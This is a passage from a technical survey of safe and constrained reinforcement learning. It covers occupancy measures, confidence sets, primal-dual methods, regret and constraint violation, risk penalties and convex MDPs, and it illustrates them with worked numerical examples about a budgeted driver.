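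Suppose the budgeted driver's table d_1 is (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) for (slow, fast, climb), and the always-fast driver's table d_2 is (0, 0.55, 0.45). The best classifier gives a fast step a probability of 0.22/0.77, or about 0.29, of coming from d_1, so the log-ratio is log 0.4, or about −0.92. Climbing gives the same values. But only d_1 contains slow steps, so their true log-ratio is infinite, and further training pushes the classifier's estimate of it up without limit. Large finite ratios are also hard to learn. Telling a ratio of 1,000 from one of 10,000 requires examples from the policy that rarely produces the pair, and a sample of a few thousand may contain none. A flexible classifier may also memorise its training pairs, which makes the two policies look more different than they are. Whenever the policy changes, so does d_1, and the classifier needs fresh samples.

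### Learning from a fixed record

In offline learning, the agent cannot collect new runs and has only a record of what other policies did. It can use the record if it knows how to weight it. Let D(s,a) be the share of recorded steps at (s,a), and w(s,a) = d(s,a)/D(s,a) the weight that would turn the record into the new policy's occupancy measure. Multiplying the flow equation of each state by an arbitrary function f(s) and adding the results gives

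Σ_{s,a} w(s,a)D(s,a)f(s) = (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)f(s) + γ Σ_{s,a,s′} w(s,a)D(s,a)P(s′|s,a)f(s′)

Both sides of the equation are weighted averages over recorded transitions, except for the term for the starting states. One can therefore search for weights that are consistent with the new policy's action probabilities and satisfy the equation for many choices of f.

No such weights exist for a pair that the new policy visits and the record lacks. If all the recorded drivers went slow and never left the Road, the record contains nothing about fast driving or climbing. The Ditch time of a driver who always goes fast could then be 0, if fast driving is harmless, or 0.9, if the first fast step always ends in the Ditch and climbing never works. If the record contains the pair but only rarely, the estimates have large errors. With 100 fast drives in 10,000 recorded steps, the standard error is 0.05 for the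 estimated chance of going into the Ditch and about 0.025 for the estimated Ditch time of a driver who always goes fast, even if the chance of climbing out is known exactly. With 5,000 fast drives in the same number of steps, the standard error of the Ditch time would be 0.0035. More data of the same kind does not help if the recorded drivers went fast only in dry weather and the record does not mention the weather.

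One remedy is to restrict the new policy to well-covered state-action pairs. Another is to choose how the data are collected. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore before the user specifies how to weigh its objectives. During exploration, the reward for a pair is a measure of uncertainty that shrinks with more visits, so the agent seeks out pairs it has rarely visited. All the data come from safe policies, which limits what the agent can observe, but it will later choose only among safe policies too. After T episodes of exploration and K rounds of planning, the shortfall from the best safe policy is of order 1/√T + 1/√K for any preference the user then specifies.

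### Confidence sets and occupancies of triples

An agent that can explore may estimate the transition probabilities by counting, so that P̂(s′|s,a) is the fraction of visits to (s,a) that led to s′. A confidence set contains all transition probabilities close enough to these fractions, and is wide enough to include the true ones with high probability. Efroni and colleagues allow a deviation of roughly √(P̂(1−P̂)/n) + 1/n after n visits to (s,a), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The interval is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1, because their estimates vary less from sample to sample.

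The constants and logarithms matter in practice. The interval that Li and colleagues use has a half-width of √(2 ln(2mTH|S|²|A|/δ)/n) after n observations, for m objectives, T episodes of H steps and a failure probability of δ. With one objective, two states, two actions, 1,000 episodes of ten steps and δ = 0.05, the half-width is still 0.17 for an action that the agent took at the same step in every episode. After 100 observations it is 0.55, so the interval rules out almost nothing.

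Efroni and colleagues have the agent plan optimistically. In each episode, it finds the policy and the transition probabilities within the confidence set that together give the best predicted result, and then follows that policy. If the set contains the true probabilities, the optimal policy is among the candidates, so the predicted result is at least as good as the true optimum. When the prediction is too optimistic, the agent has usually visited the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities it had wrong, and the confidence intervals for those pairs shrink.

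This planning problem no longer looks linear, because the flow equations multiply the unknown P(s′|s,a) by the unknown d(s,a). The solution is to treat the product as a single unknown, the occupancy of a triple:

z(s,a,s′) = P(s′|s,a)d(s,a)

Summing over s′ gives back d(s,a). The flow equation for a state s becomes

Σ_{a,s′} z(s,a,s′) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} z(s′,a,s)

which contains no transition probabilities. They appear only in the confidence intervals. If the deviation allowed for a triple is β(s,a,s′), the interval becomes

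(P̂ − β) Σ_y z(s,a,y) ≤ z(s,a,s′) ≤ (P̂ + β) Σ_y z(s,a,y)

where y runs over all next states. This is linear in z because P̂ and β are known numbers. The rewards and costs are linear too, so the whole problem is again a linear program. Dividing z(s,a,s′) by d(s,a) recovers the transition probabilities that the program chose, and the policy follows from d as before. The price is size, since there is now one unknown for each triple. Efroni and colleagues use a separate table for each of H steps, which makes the number of unknowns proportional to |S|²|A|H. They also give a program smaller by a factor of |S|, which keeps the estimated probabilities fixed and makes uncertain pairs look cheaper instead. Its errors grow at the same leading rate, but the remaining terms are much larger when there are many states.

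Suppose the driver knows the chance of climbing out of the Ditch, but knows only that fast driving leads there with probability between 0.44 and 0.56. The true probability is 0.5, and the budget for the Ditch is 0.18.

| Assumed chance | Promised return | Chance of going fast on the Road | True Ditch time | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (optimistic) | 1.07 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.044 |
| 0.50 (correct) | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.040 |
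| 0.56 (pessimistic) | 1.016 | 0.24 | 0.164 | 1.036 |

The optimistic driver exceeds the budget but collects more observations of fast driving, while the pessimistic driver stays within the budget and gets a slightly lower return.

Pessimistic planning is harder than optimistic planning in larger problems. An optimistic program chooses the policy and the transition probabilities to optimize the same objective, whereas a cautious agent needs a policy that performs acceptably for every P in the set. MDPs of this kind are called robust. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that they lose some convenient properties of ordinary MDPs when the uncertainty has a general form, but that efficient methods are available if the probabilities can vary independently for each state or each state-action pair. The intervals above have this form because they are defined separately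 for each pair. For a fixed policy, finding the worst-case cost is again a linear program over triples, and this is enough for the safe learning methods described below.

### Learning the policy and the price together

Linear programs with an unknown for every triple are impractical for large state spaces. Primal-dual methods avoid them by using the multiplier λ as a price. They alternate between two steps:

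1. Improve the policy for the single reward r − λc, using any method for unconstrained MDPs.
2. Estimate the policy's average cost C and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − b)), where η is a step size.

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays under it. Both steps work with sampled runs and don't need a table of occupancies.

For the driver with a budget of 0.18, the correct price is 2/9. At that price, always going slow, always going fast and every mixture of the two earn the same penalised return. Suppose step 1 finds the exact best policy for the current price, η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0. Going fast is best for the first nine rounds. Each of them exceeds the budget by 0.27 and raises λ by 0.027, so λ is 0.243 after the ninth. The next rounds are as follows.

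| Round | λ | Best policy | Ditch time | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | always slow | 0 | −0.018 |
| 11 | 0.225 | always slow | 0 | −0.018 |
| 12 | 0.207 | always fast | 0.45 | +0.027 |
| 13 | 0.234 | always slow | 0 | −0.018 |
| 14 | 0.216 | always fast | 0.45 | +0.027 |
| 15 | 0.243 | always slow | 0 | −0.018 |

Rounds 10 to 14 repeat forever. The policy is never close to the right one, which goes fast on the Road with probability 11/41. A smaller η makes λ swing less but does not change this, because the best policy still jumps from one extreme to the other as λ crosses 2/9.

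If the policy changes gradually in step 1, it oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. While λ is above 2/9, the probability of going fast keeps falling, even after the driver is back within the budget. By the time λ drops below 2/9, the driver is going much too slowly, and the same overshoot then happens in the other direction. Similarly, a pendulum moves fastest as it passes its resting point.

### Averages and last iterates

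The driver always goes fast in two of the five repeating rounds and always goes slow in the other three. The average of the five occupancy measures is (0.60, 0.22, 0.18), which is the optimal table. Most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods rely on this kind of averaging. They show that the average over all rounds approaches the optimum, even if no single round comes near it.

To combine its past policies into a single policy, the agent has to average their occupancy measures rather than their action probabilities, so it needs an estimate of each measure. It can instead store all the past policies and choose one at random before each run, but then some runs still follow the always-fast policy.

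Ding and colleagues object that averages hide oscillation and overshooting, a serious defect where safety matters. They also criticize the common practice of updating the Lagrange multiplier much more slowly than the policy, because such methods are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune. Their methods update both at the same rate, and they prove that the policy itself converges (last-iterate convergence).

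One of their methods adds a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on the size of λ. The driver's best probability of going fast then changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping, and there is a single point at which both stop changing. The added terms shift that point slightly off the true optimum, so they have to be small, which makes progress slow. The theorem gives a bound of order 1/ε⁶, up to logarithms, on the number of iterations needed to bring both the shortfall in return and the overrun below ε. Reducing ε tenfold therefore multiplies the bound by about a million.

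Their other method, optimistic gradient, first takes a provisional step using the previous round's gradient. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the gradient at the provisional position. The policy and the Lagrange multiplier are thus each updated using an estimate of the other's next value, which damps the swings. The number of iterations grows only with the square of log(1/ε), but the theorem makes two assumptions. Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, which is not true for a driver who always starts on the Road, and all optimal policies must share the same state occupancy. The main theorems for both methods also assume that the agent can compute the value of each policy exactly, so they concern optimisation more than learning from runs. Ding and colleagues also analyse a version of the method with the added terms that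 uses samples.

In either method, setting a budget slightly tighter than the true one ensures that the final policy does not exceed the true budget. This guarantee does not cover the policies the agent followed while learning.

### Regret and constraint violation

To judge a whole period of learning, researchers add up the errors over K episodes. Let π_k be the policy in episode k, C(π_k) its expected cost, and J* the best return within the budget. Regret and violation are

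Σ_k [J* − J(π_k)] and Σ_k [C(π_k) − b]

If these sums grow more slowly than K, for example like √K, the average error per episode goes to zero.

This definition is weak because a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. It can therefore miss large violations, as with the driver who alternates between the extremes. The strong definition counts only the positive terms.

| Over 1,000 rounds | Signed sum (weak) | Positive parts only (strong) |
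|---|---|---|
| Return below 1.04 | −0.5 | 23.8 |
| Ditch time above 0.18 | 2.25 | 109.35 |

The driver went fast, and so broke the limit, in 405 of 1,000 rounds. This is still excellent learning by the weak definition, since the regret is negative and the violation never exceeds 2.43. Under the strong definition, regret and violation both grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Primal-dual methods give weak guarantees almost automatically. Each overrun raises λ by η times its size, so if λ starts at 0, the sum of signed violations cannot exceed the current λ divided by η. An upper bound on λ therefore limits this sum, but not the sum of the positive parts. Efroni and colleagues proved strong bounds of order √K for their linear-programming methods but only weak ones for their primal-dual methods, and left open whether multiplier-based methods could do better.

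Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, partly settled this question with a method that achieves strong bounds of order √K. They attribute the earlier difficulty to the optimisation methods and not to the proofs. Their policy step maximises

J(π) − (1/2η) max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b))²

Because the penalty grows with the square of the overrun, it breaks the tie at the correct multiplier, λ = 2/9, where the driver's only optimal choice is now to spend exactly 18% of the time in the Ditch. If the driver starts from λ = 0 with η = 10, it spends 20.2% of the first round in the Ditch. The multiplier then moves to exactly 2/9, and every later round meets the budget.

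The squared term is not linear in the occupancy measure, so step 1 is no longer an ordinary MDP. It is still a convex problem over occupancy measures, and Müller and colleagues solve it by repeatedly replacing the objective with a linear approximation, which gives an MDP each time. Their method requires more prior knowledge than that of Efroni and colleagues. The agent must know a policy that stays strictly below the budget and a lower bound on how much of the budget it leaves unused, and it must follow this policy for an initial period that can grow with the inverse square of that amount. In their example, a racing car has to stay on the track, and driving very slowly would be a suitable starting policy.

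A strong bound limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the positive overruns sum to √K, at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. With a million episodes and ε = 0.01, this allows 100,000 such episodes, or one in ten. Constants and logarithmic factors make the bound larger still.

### Keeping to the budget in every episode

Some applications cannot accept any overruns, including early ones. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot meet this demand, since it has to try actions before it knows what they cost. Methods with zero violation therefore usually start from a known safe policy and mix in a new one only as often as the budget permits. Suppose that the safe policy costs at most β < b, and that the new one costs at most w under the worst transition probabilities in the confidence set. If w exceeds the budget, the agent tosses a coin before the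 episode and follows the safe policy with probability

ψ = (w − b)/(w − β)

The expected cost is then at most ψβ + (1−ψ)w = b. A driver who knows nothing about a new policy has to assume w = 1. If the safe policy is always to go slow, with β = 0, the driver can try the new policy in 18% of episodes. If the safe policy already spends up to 17% of its time in the Ditch, the driver can try the new policy in only 1.2% of episodes. Learning is therefore slow when the safe policy uses most of the budget.

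Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, determine how much the starting policy has to matter. The transition probabilities and the distribution of the costs are fixed but unknown, while the losses that the agent wants to minimise may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Let m be the unused budget of the starting policy and M the largest amount that any policy could leave unused. In 2025, Stradi and others had given a method with zero violation and regret of order √K/m² for m below 1. Zuo and Stradi first improve this to √K/m by a closer analysis of the same method. Their new method then searches for a better safe policy before it tries to reduce losses. It uses optimistic estimates to choose a candidate and to bound M from above, and pessimistic estimates to check the candidate. It stops searching once it has a policy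 that is certain to leave at least M/2 unused. The regret is then of order

√K/M + 1/(mM)

Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the model, this is about 6,100 for the driver with m = 0.01 and M = 0.18 over a million episodes, compared with 100,000 for √K/m.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no method with zero violation can improve on this dependence on K, m and M, except by logarithmic factors. The term 1/(mM) comes from a case with two unfamiliar actions, one with a low constraint cost and one with a high constraint cost. The agent does not know which is which, so a policy that is certain to be safe can use either only rarely, and telling them apart takes many episodes.

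Li and colleagues combine most of the techniques above in a method for several objectives. The method updates an occupancy measure over triples in the direction of optimistic rewards, projects it onto the confidence set by solving a convex problem, and then mixes the resulting policy with a known safe one. At the end, it averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it followed and converts the average into one policy. Each measure satisfies the budget and the set of such measures is convex, so the average satisfies the budget too. The objective gives more weight to goals that are far below their best safe values, which makes it non-linear but still convex in the occupancy measure. The shortfall of the final policy is of order 1/√K.

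In this last step, the algorithm as stated averages the occupancy measures under the true transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. A practical version would have to use estimates, and the proof that the final policy is safe does not apply to them without changes. Choosing one of the past policies at random before each run avoids the problem but loses the convenience of a single policy.

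Li and colleagues also weaken the assumptions. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can follow that policy until it has estimated the cost well enough, without exceeding the budget. If it knows no safe policy, it exceeds the budget during an initial search, but the total violation does not keep growing with the number of episodes.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Error in return | Excess cost |
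|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, Efroni and colleagues | none, if some policy meets the budget | √K, strong | √K, strong |
| Primal-dual, Efroni and colleagues | none, if some policy stays strictly below the budget | √K, weak | √K, weak |
| Squared penalty, Müller and colleagues | a strictly safe policy and its unused budget | √K, strong | √K, strong |
| Search for a safer start, Zuo and Stradi | a strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost | √K/M + 1/(mM) | 0 |
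| Averaged occupancies, Li and colleagues | a strictly safe policy | 1/√K for the final policy | 0 |
| The same with an initial search, Li and colleagues | none, if some policy stays strictly below the budget | 1/√K for the final policy | constant total |

All these guarantees hold only with high probability. "Zero violation" means that an episode's expected cost, which averages over the coin toss at its start, stays within the budget. Individual runs can still exceed it.

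### Small finite models and neural networks

The learning guarantees in the table are for models with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can visit and count every relevant pair. Even for these models, the bounds may be too large to be useful in practice. The bound of Li and colleagues multiplies 1/√K by H³|S|^{3/2}√|A| and by a factor of at least 1 that grows as the known policy gets closer to the budget. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the factors other than 1/√K multiply to at least two million. If an episode's reward is at most 10, reducing the bound to 1 would take about four trillion episodes. The method may do far better than its bound, but the theorem does not establish this.

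Ding and colleagues extend one of their convergence theorems to policies with a limited number of parameters, which are usual when there are too many states to list. The result includes error terms for how badly the chosen family of functions fits the true values. It guarantees an accuracy of ε for the final policy only if these errors are of order ε⁸. A very wide neural network might fit that well, but this is hard to verify.

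Ding and colleagues also compared four primal-dual methods in experiments. A standard method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. Another method sets λ with a PID controller, which responds to the overrun's size, accumulated total and rate of change. It hardly oscillated but earned much less reward than was possible. Their optimistic method met the constraint and earned the highest reward of the four, and the method with added randomness came close to that reward. These results agree with the theory, since the standard method lacks a last-iterate guarantee.

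Müller and colleagues cite successful deep reinforcement learning experiments with PID controllers by Stooke and others, who offer no guarantees. Moskovitz and others had success with optimistic gradients, but their theorem covers only an idealised version of the algorithm that is given the whole model.

The benchmark by Ray and colleagues tested neural-network policies for simulated robots on 18 tasks, such as reaching a goal or pushing a box among hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a total cost limit of 25. Two standard algorithms with a learned multiplier roughly met the limit by the end of training, but earned less reward than their unconstrained versions. Constrained policy optimization, which is designed to respect the limit at every update, generally exceeded it, and Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in its approximations. They also recommended reporting the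 average cost over all of training, because a policy that ends up within the limit may have caused many accidents while it was learning.

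## Risk as a function of the occupancy measure

A cost budget limits a weighted sum of the entries of d. Some concerns about an agent's behaviour do not take this form, such as how unevenly its rewards arrive, how long it stays in the worst of several danger zones, or how far it departs from a demonstration. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, proposed a penalty on the occupancy measure as a whole:

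maximise Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a) − κF(d)

subject to the flow equations and d(s,a) ≥ 0. The risk function F assigns a number to each occupancy measure, and κ > 0 is its weight against the return. Zhang and colleagues call such a function "caution". If F is convex, every local maximum over the occupancy polytope is also a global one. Dividing d(s,a) by d(s) then gives the policy, as with a linear objective, but the best d may now lie between the corners of the polytope, so the policy may have to randomise.

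### Risk measures of the return

The more common approach replaces the expected return with a measure that also depends on how much the return varies between runs. The best plan can then be inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent that solved the problem again later would no longer choose it. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of such measures, gives an example from a 1976 paper by Jaquette. With γ = 0.5, an agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. The safe gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, an average of 1.4. The bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. The agent values an uncertain discounted total R at −log E[e^{−R}], which is less than the mean of R but close to it when the stakes are small.

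| Choice, seen from the start | Stakes multiplied by | Value of safe gamble | Value of bold gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The best plan is therefore to take the safe gamble once and the bold one at every later choice, where discounting makes the stakes smaller still. But the agent's situation at the second choice is the same as at the start, so if it solves the problem again, it will choose the safe gamble. Bellman's equation assigns one best action to each state, so it cannot describe the original plan.

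One standard remedy applies the risk measure at every step to the value of the next state, instead of once to the total. This restores a Bellman equation, and the agent in the example then always takes the safe gamble. The other keeps the original objective and adds the reward collected so far and the current discount to the state, which makes the problem much larger.

Zhang and colleagues object that earlier methods, including modified Bellman equations, do not find near-optimal solutions in polynomial time even for finite MDPs. This seems too broad for the step-by-step measure in the example. Changing every next-state value by at most ε changes that measure by at most ε, so each application of the modified Bellman equation multiplies the error by at most γ. The objection is fairer for risk measures of the total return, which methods based on step-by-step measures do not optimise.

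### Four kinds of caution

In the following examples, d_0 is the occupancy measure of a demonstrator, and d(S_j) is the total occupancy of a set of states S_j.

| Purpose | F(d) | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more than a share 1−δ of the time in a safe set S_0 | −log(d(S_0) − (1−δ)) | convex |
| Limit exposure to the worst of several danger sets | the largest of d(S_1), …, d(S_m) | convex |
| Reduce the variance of the reward per step | Σ d(s,a)r(s,a)² − (Σ d(s,a)r(s,a))² | concave |
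| Stay close to demonstrated behaviour | Σ d(s,a) log(d(s,a)/d_0(s,a)) | convex |

The first is a log barrier. Since −log is convex and d(S_0) is linear in d, the composition is convex. It grows without limit as the time in the safe set falls towards the required share. For the driver with an 18% limit on Ditch time x, the penalised return is

1 + 2x/9 + κ log(0.18 − x)

and its maximum is at x = 0.18 − 4.5κ as long as κ is below 0.04. With κ = 0.01, the driver spends 13.5% of the time in the Ditch. The unused budget is κ divided by the shadow price of 2/9. Zhang and colleagues also use a sum of barriers to impose minimum returns on several tasks, and write that the policy will meet all of them if the penalty weight is large enough. In fact any positive weight is enough, because the barrier is infinite at the limit. A larger weight only adds a wider margin. The barrier does require that some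 policy stay strictly within every limit, so it cannot impose an outright ban.

The largest exposure is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions. Suppose one route spends 30% of the time near a cliff and 10% near a river, and another spends 10% near the cliff and 30% near the river. Each has a largest exposure of 0.3, but choosing between them by a coin toss before the run lowers it to 0.2. One can include this risk in the linear program by adding an unknown z, requiring z ≥ d(S_j) for every danger set, and subtracting κz from the return. Zhang and colleagues use the same form for an agent with several tasks, where the risk is the negative of the agent's lowest return.

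The rewards in the driver's table are deterministic, so the variance formula needs only their squares. A driver who always goes slow earns 1 at every step and has a variance of 0. For a driver who always goes fast, the average squared reward is 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 and the variance is 2.2 − 1.1² = 0.99. The mixture (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) has a variance of 0.3984, slightly more than the weighted average of 0.396. In general, mixing two occupancy measures with weights 1−q and q gives the weighted average of their variances plus q(1−q) times the squared difference between their returns. The variance is therefore concave, so subtracting it makes the objective non-concave. The driver's best policy is always to go fast if κ is below about 0.101 and always to go slow if κ is above it.

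A larger difference in returns makes the problem more serious. Suppose a worker chooses once between a job that pays 1 at every step and one that pays 2. Both have zero variance, so the second job is better. But if the worker takes it with probability q, the penalised return is

1 + q − κq(1−q)

With κ = 3, this is 1 at q = 0, 0.83 at q = 0.1, 0.75 at q = 0.5 and 2 at q = 1. A search that starts at the lower-paid job and accepts only small improvements therefore never leaves it.

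Caution, like a budget, can make plans inconsistent over time. Suppose the worker is equally likely to start in a town with only the lower-paid job or in one with both jobs. Planning in advance with κ = 3, the worker would refuse the better job, because taking it would raise the average pay by 0.5 but also raise the variance by 0.25, for a penalty of 0.75. A worker who arrived in the second town and solved the problem again would accept the better job. Choosing the whole table d at once avoids the computational difficulty, because it does not rely on Bellman's principle, but the agent still has to keep to a plan made for the original starting distribution.

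The fourth function is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's measure and the demonstrator's, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the demonstrator's measure is (0.60, 0.22, 0.18), the divergence is 0.51 for always slow and 0.92 for always fast. The best table is a mixture with weight 0.64 on always fast when κ = 0.1 and 0.42 when κ = 1, compared with the demonstrator's 0.4. If the demonstrator never went fast, any fast driving would make the divergence infinite. When the demonstrations show only the states, one can compare the state occupancies instead. Later work uses such penalties to prevent reward hacking.

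### An algorithm that learns from samples

When F is convex, Zhang and colleagues solve the problem with a primal-dual method. It attaches a multiplier v(s) to the flow equation of each state, which gives the Lagrangian

L(v,d) = (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)v(s) + Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − v(s) ] − κF(d)

The algorithm looks for the table d that maximises L and the multipliers that minimise it. Each round has three steps:

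1. Draw a starting state from ρ and a state-action pair (s,a) from the current table, or occasionally from a uniform distribution. A simulator provides a reward and a next state s′.
2. Change v by a small amount, so that on average it rises in states whose occupancy in the table exceeds what starts there and flows in, and falls where the occupancy is too low.
3. Multiply each entry of d by the exponential of a small step along the estimated gradient of L, and rescale the table to sum to 1.

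The multiplication keeps every entry positive. The table may violate the flow equations during the rounds, because the multipliers enforce them only gradually. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the tables.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to bring the error in the normalised objective below ε is, up to a constant factor,

|S||A| log(|S||A|) (1 + 2κσ)² / ((1−γ)² ε²)

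where σ is the largest absolute value of any entry of a gradient of F. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and κσ = 0.5, this is about 96 million, compared with 24 million when κ = 0. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows linearly with the number of state-action pairs, as the best bounds without a risk penalty do. The average table violates the flow equations by little enough that the policy recovered from it falls short of the optimum by at most about 2ε.

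The theorem's assumptions exclude some of the examples. The gradient of F must be bounded on every table that sums to 1, including tables that no policy can produce. The log barrier for an 18% limit does not meet this condition. It is undefined at the algorithm's starting table, which makes all pairs equally likely and so puts the driver in the Ditch a third of the time. For the KL divergence, Zhang and colleagues keep every entry above a small floor, such as 10^{−15}. The simulator must also produce a transition from any pair on request, which an agent learning by acting in the world usually cannot do.

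They introduce a second distribution μ and replace the variance with an expression that equals it when μ = d. A quadratic penalty pulls μ towards d. The expression is convex in d for a fixed μ, so the algorithm can improve d and μ in turn. The theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point of this substitute problem, where small changes bring little further improvement. This guarantee does not rule out an answer like the worker's lower-paid job.

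Their experiments used a 10 by 10 grid with four moves and random slips. In the first experiment, two routes led from the start to the goal, and cells near one of them had strongly negative rewards. The policy with the variance penalty took the other route. Over 100 simulated runs, its discounted return had a similar mean to the risk-neutral policy's but a lower variance. The penalty applied to the variance per step, so the lower variance of the return is an empirical result for this grid and does not follow from the penalty's definition.

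The second experiment tested the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy in a grid where some cells earned −5, the others earned 0.3 and the goal earned 1. They then raised the −5 to 0, changed the chance of slipping, and trained a new policy that was penalised for diverging from the old one. The new policy still avoided the cells that had earned −5, which they compare to a mouse that refuses food it once found electrified, even after the current is off. It also learned faster and spent less time in unrewarding states than an unpenalised policy. The mouse comparison suggests a drawback, since the penalty would have discouraged the new policy from entering those cells even if they had become the best place to go. One small grid is not enough to show how often such a penalty helps.

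### Convex MDPs and a changing reward

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, treat these problems in general. A convex MDP asks for the occupancy measure that minimises a convex function G(d). Caution with a convex F is the case

G(d) = −Σ_{s,a} d(s,a)r(s,a) + κF(d)

Imitation, exploration and constrained MDPs also fit this form. Zahavy and colleagues show that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can solve a convex MDP if it receives a suitable sequence of rewards.

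Their method uses the fact that a convex function (if it has no jumps) is the upper envelope of the linear functions that never exceed it. If u(s,a) gives the slopes of such a function, its greatest possible height depends on the Fenchel conjugate

G*(u) = max_x [ Σ_{s,a} u(s,a)x(s,a) − G(x) ]

and the original function is

G(d) = max_u [ Σ_{s,a} u(s,a)d(s,a) − G*(u) ]

Minimising G is therefore a game in which a policy player chooses d to make the bracket small and a cost player chooses u to make it large. For a fixed u, the policy player solves an ordinary MDP with reward −u(s,a). Because the bracket is linear in d and concave in u, the order of the two choices does not affect the value of the game.

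Zahavy and colleagues prove that finding the best u and using −u as a fixed reward fails in general, because some convex objectives have only randomised optimal policies. The correct price did not determine the budgeted driver's policy for the same reason. The solution is to let the reward change and average the resulting occupancy measures.

Suppose the driver wants to maximise the entropy of the occupancy measure,

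H(d) = −Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) log d(s,a)

which is largest when all pairs are equally common. Here G(d) = −H(d), and the cost player can simply use the gradient of G at the average measure so far. The reward for a pair is then −log d(s,a), after dropping a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. Rare pairs therefore earn more.

The starting measure (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) gives rewards of 0.51 for slow, 1.51 for fast and 1.71 for climbing. Always going slow returns 0.51, while always going fast returns 0.55 × 1.51 + 0.45 × 1.71 = 1.60, so the policy player always goes fast. Averaging the starting measure with the measure for always going fast gives (0.30, 0.385, 0.315) and raises the entropy from 0.948 to 1.093. Under the new rewards, going slow is better.

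| Round | Average measure (slow, fast, climb) | Entropy | Rewards | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) | 0.948 | 0.51, 1.51, 1.71 | always fast |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.385, 0.315) | 1.093 | 1.20, 0.95, 1.16 | always slow |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.26, 0.21) | 1.012 | 0.63, 1.36, 1.56 | always fast |
| 4 | (0.40, 0.33, 0.27) | 1.086 | 0.92, 1.11, 1.31 | always fast |

Each new measure has less weight in the average than the one before, and the average approaches (0.33, 0.37, 0.30). Its entropy is 1.095, just below log 3, the entropy of an even table. The corresponding stationary policy, which no single round uses, goes fast on the Road with probability 0.52.

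This version of the game is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a convex function by solving a series of linear problems. For other choices of the two players, Zahavy and colleagues show that the error of the average is at most the sum of the players' average regrets, which typically shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds. They also extend the method to convex constraints. With a suitable learning algorithm as the policy player, the number of samples grows like 1/ε² if the cost player is given the true occupancies. If the occupancies must be estimated separately for each policy, the number grows like 1/ε³. They conjecture that reusing earlier samples to learn the transitions would restore the 1/ε² rate.

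The framework also connects two methods that seem to have different aims, through the average KL divergence of several policies' state occupancies from their mean. Ho and Ermon's imitation algorithm in effect minimises this quantity for two policies, one of which is the fixed policy of an expert. The skill-discovery algorithm DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") maximises it, so that each policy visits different states. Ho and Ermon's problem is a convex MDP, but DIAYN's is not, because it maximises a convex function. For non-convex problems the game still provides lower and upper bounds on the optimum, but these may be far apart.

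### Exploration and limits on density

Maximising the entropy of the occupancy measure is useful when the agent has no reward yet and has to gather experience for later tasks. Hazan and others called this pure exploration. Maximising this entropy differs from choosing actions at random. In a long corridor, an agent that turns left or right at random spends most of its time near the start, whereas a policy with high occupancy entropy also has to reach the ends.

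One can also limit the occupancy of each state directly. *Duality between density function and value function* (2019) uses such limits to control systems with known dynamics, including a robot and road traffic, and couples several MDPs through a shared limit on density. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to unknown transitions. They use "density" for the unnormalised state occupancy and require, for every state,

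d_min(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ d_max(s)

A patrol robot, for example, may have to spend at least 2% of its time in each room. Qin and colleagues argue that densities have a clear physical meaning and spare the designer from inventing and tuning cost functions. They also describe ordinary cost budgets as a special case of density constraints, which is true only if that term includes limits on weighted sums of densities. In a finite MDP, the inequalities above are ordinary cost budgets, at most 2|S| of them. The two differ in practice in continuous spaces, where there are infinitely many limits.

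Their algorithm is a primal-dual method like those for cost budgets, with a multiplier λ₊(s) for each state's upper limit and λ₋(s) for its lower limit. It trains the policy on the reward

r(s,a) + λ₋(s) − λ₊(s)

In continuous spaces, the method estimates densities by placing a smooth bump at each visited state, and it interpolates the multipliers between sampled states. The convergence proof allows for imperfect training of the policy but assumes a strongly convex objective. The return is linear in d and so not strongly convex, which means the proof applies only if a term is added to the objective, and this shifts the optimum.

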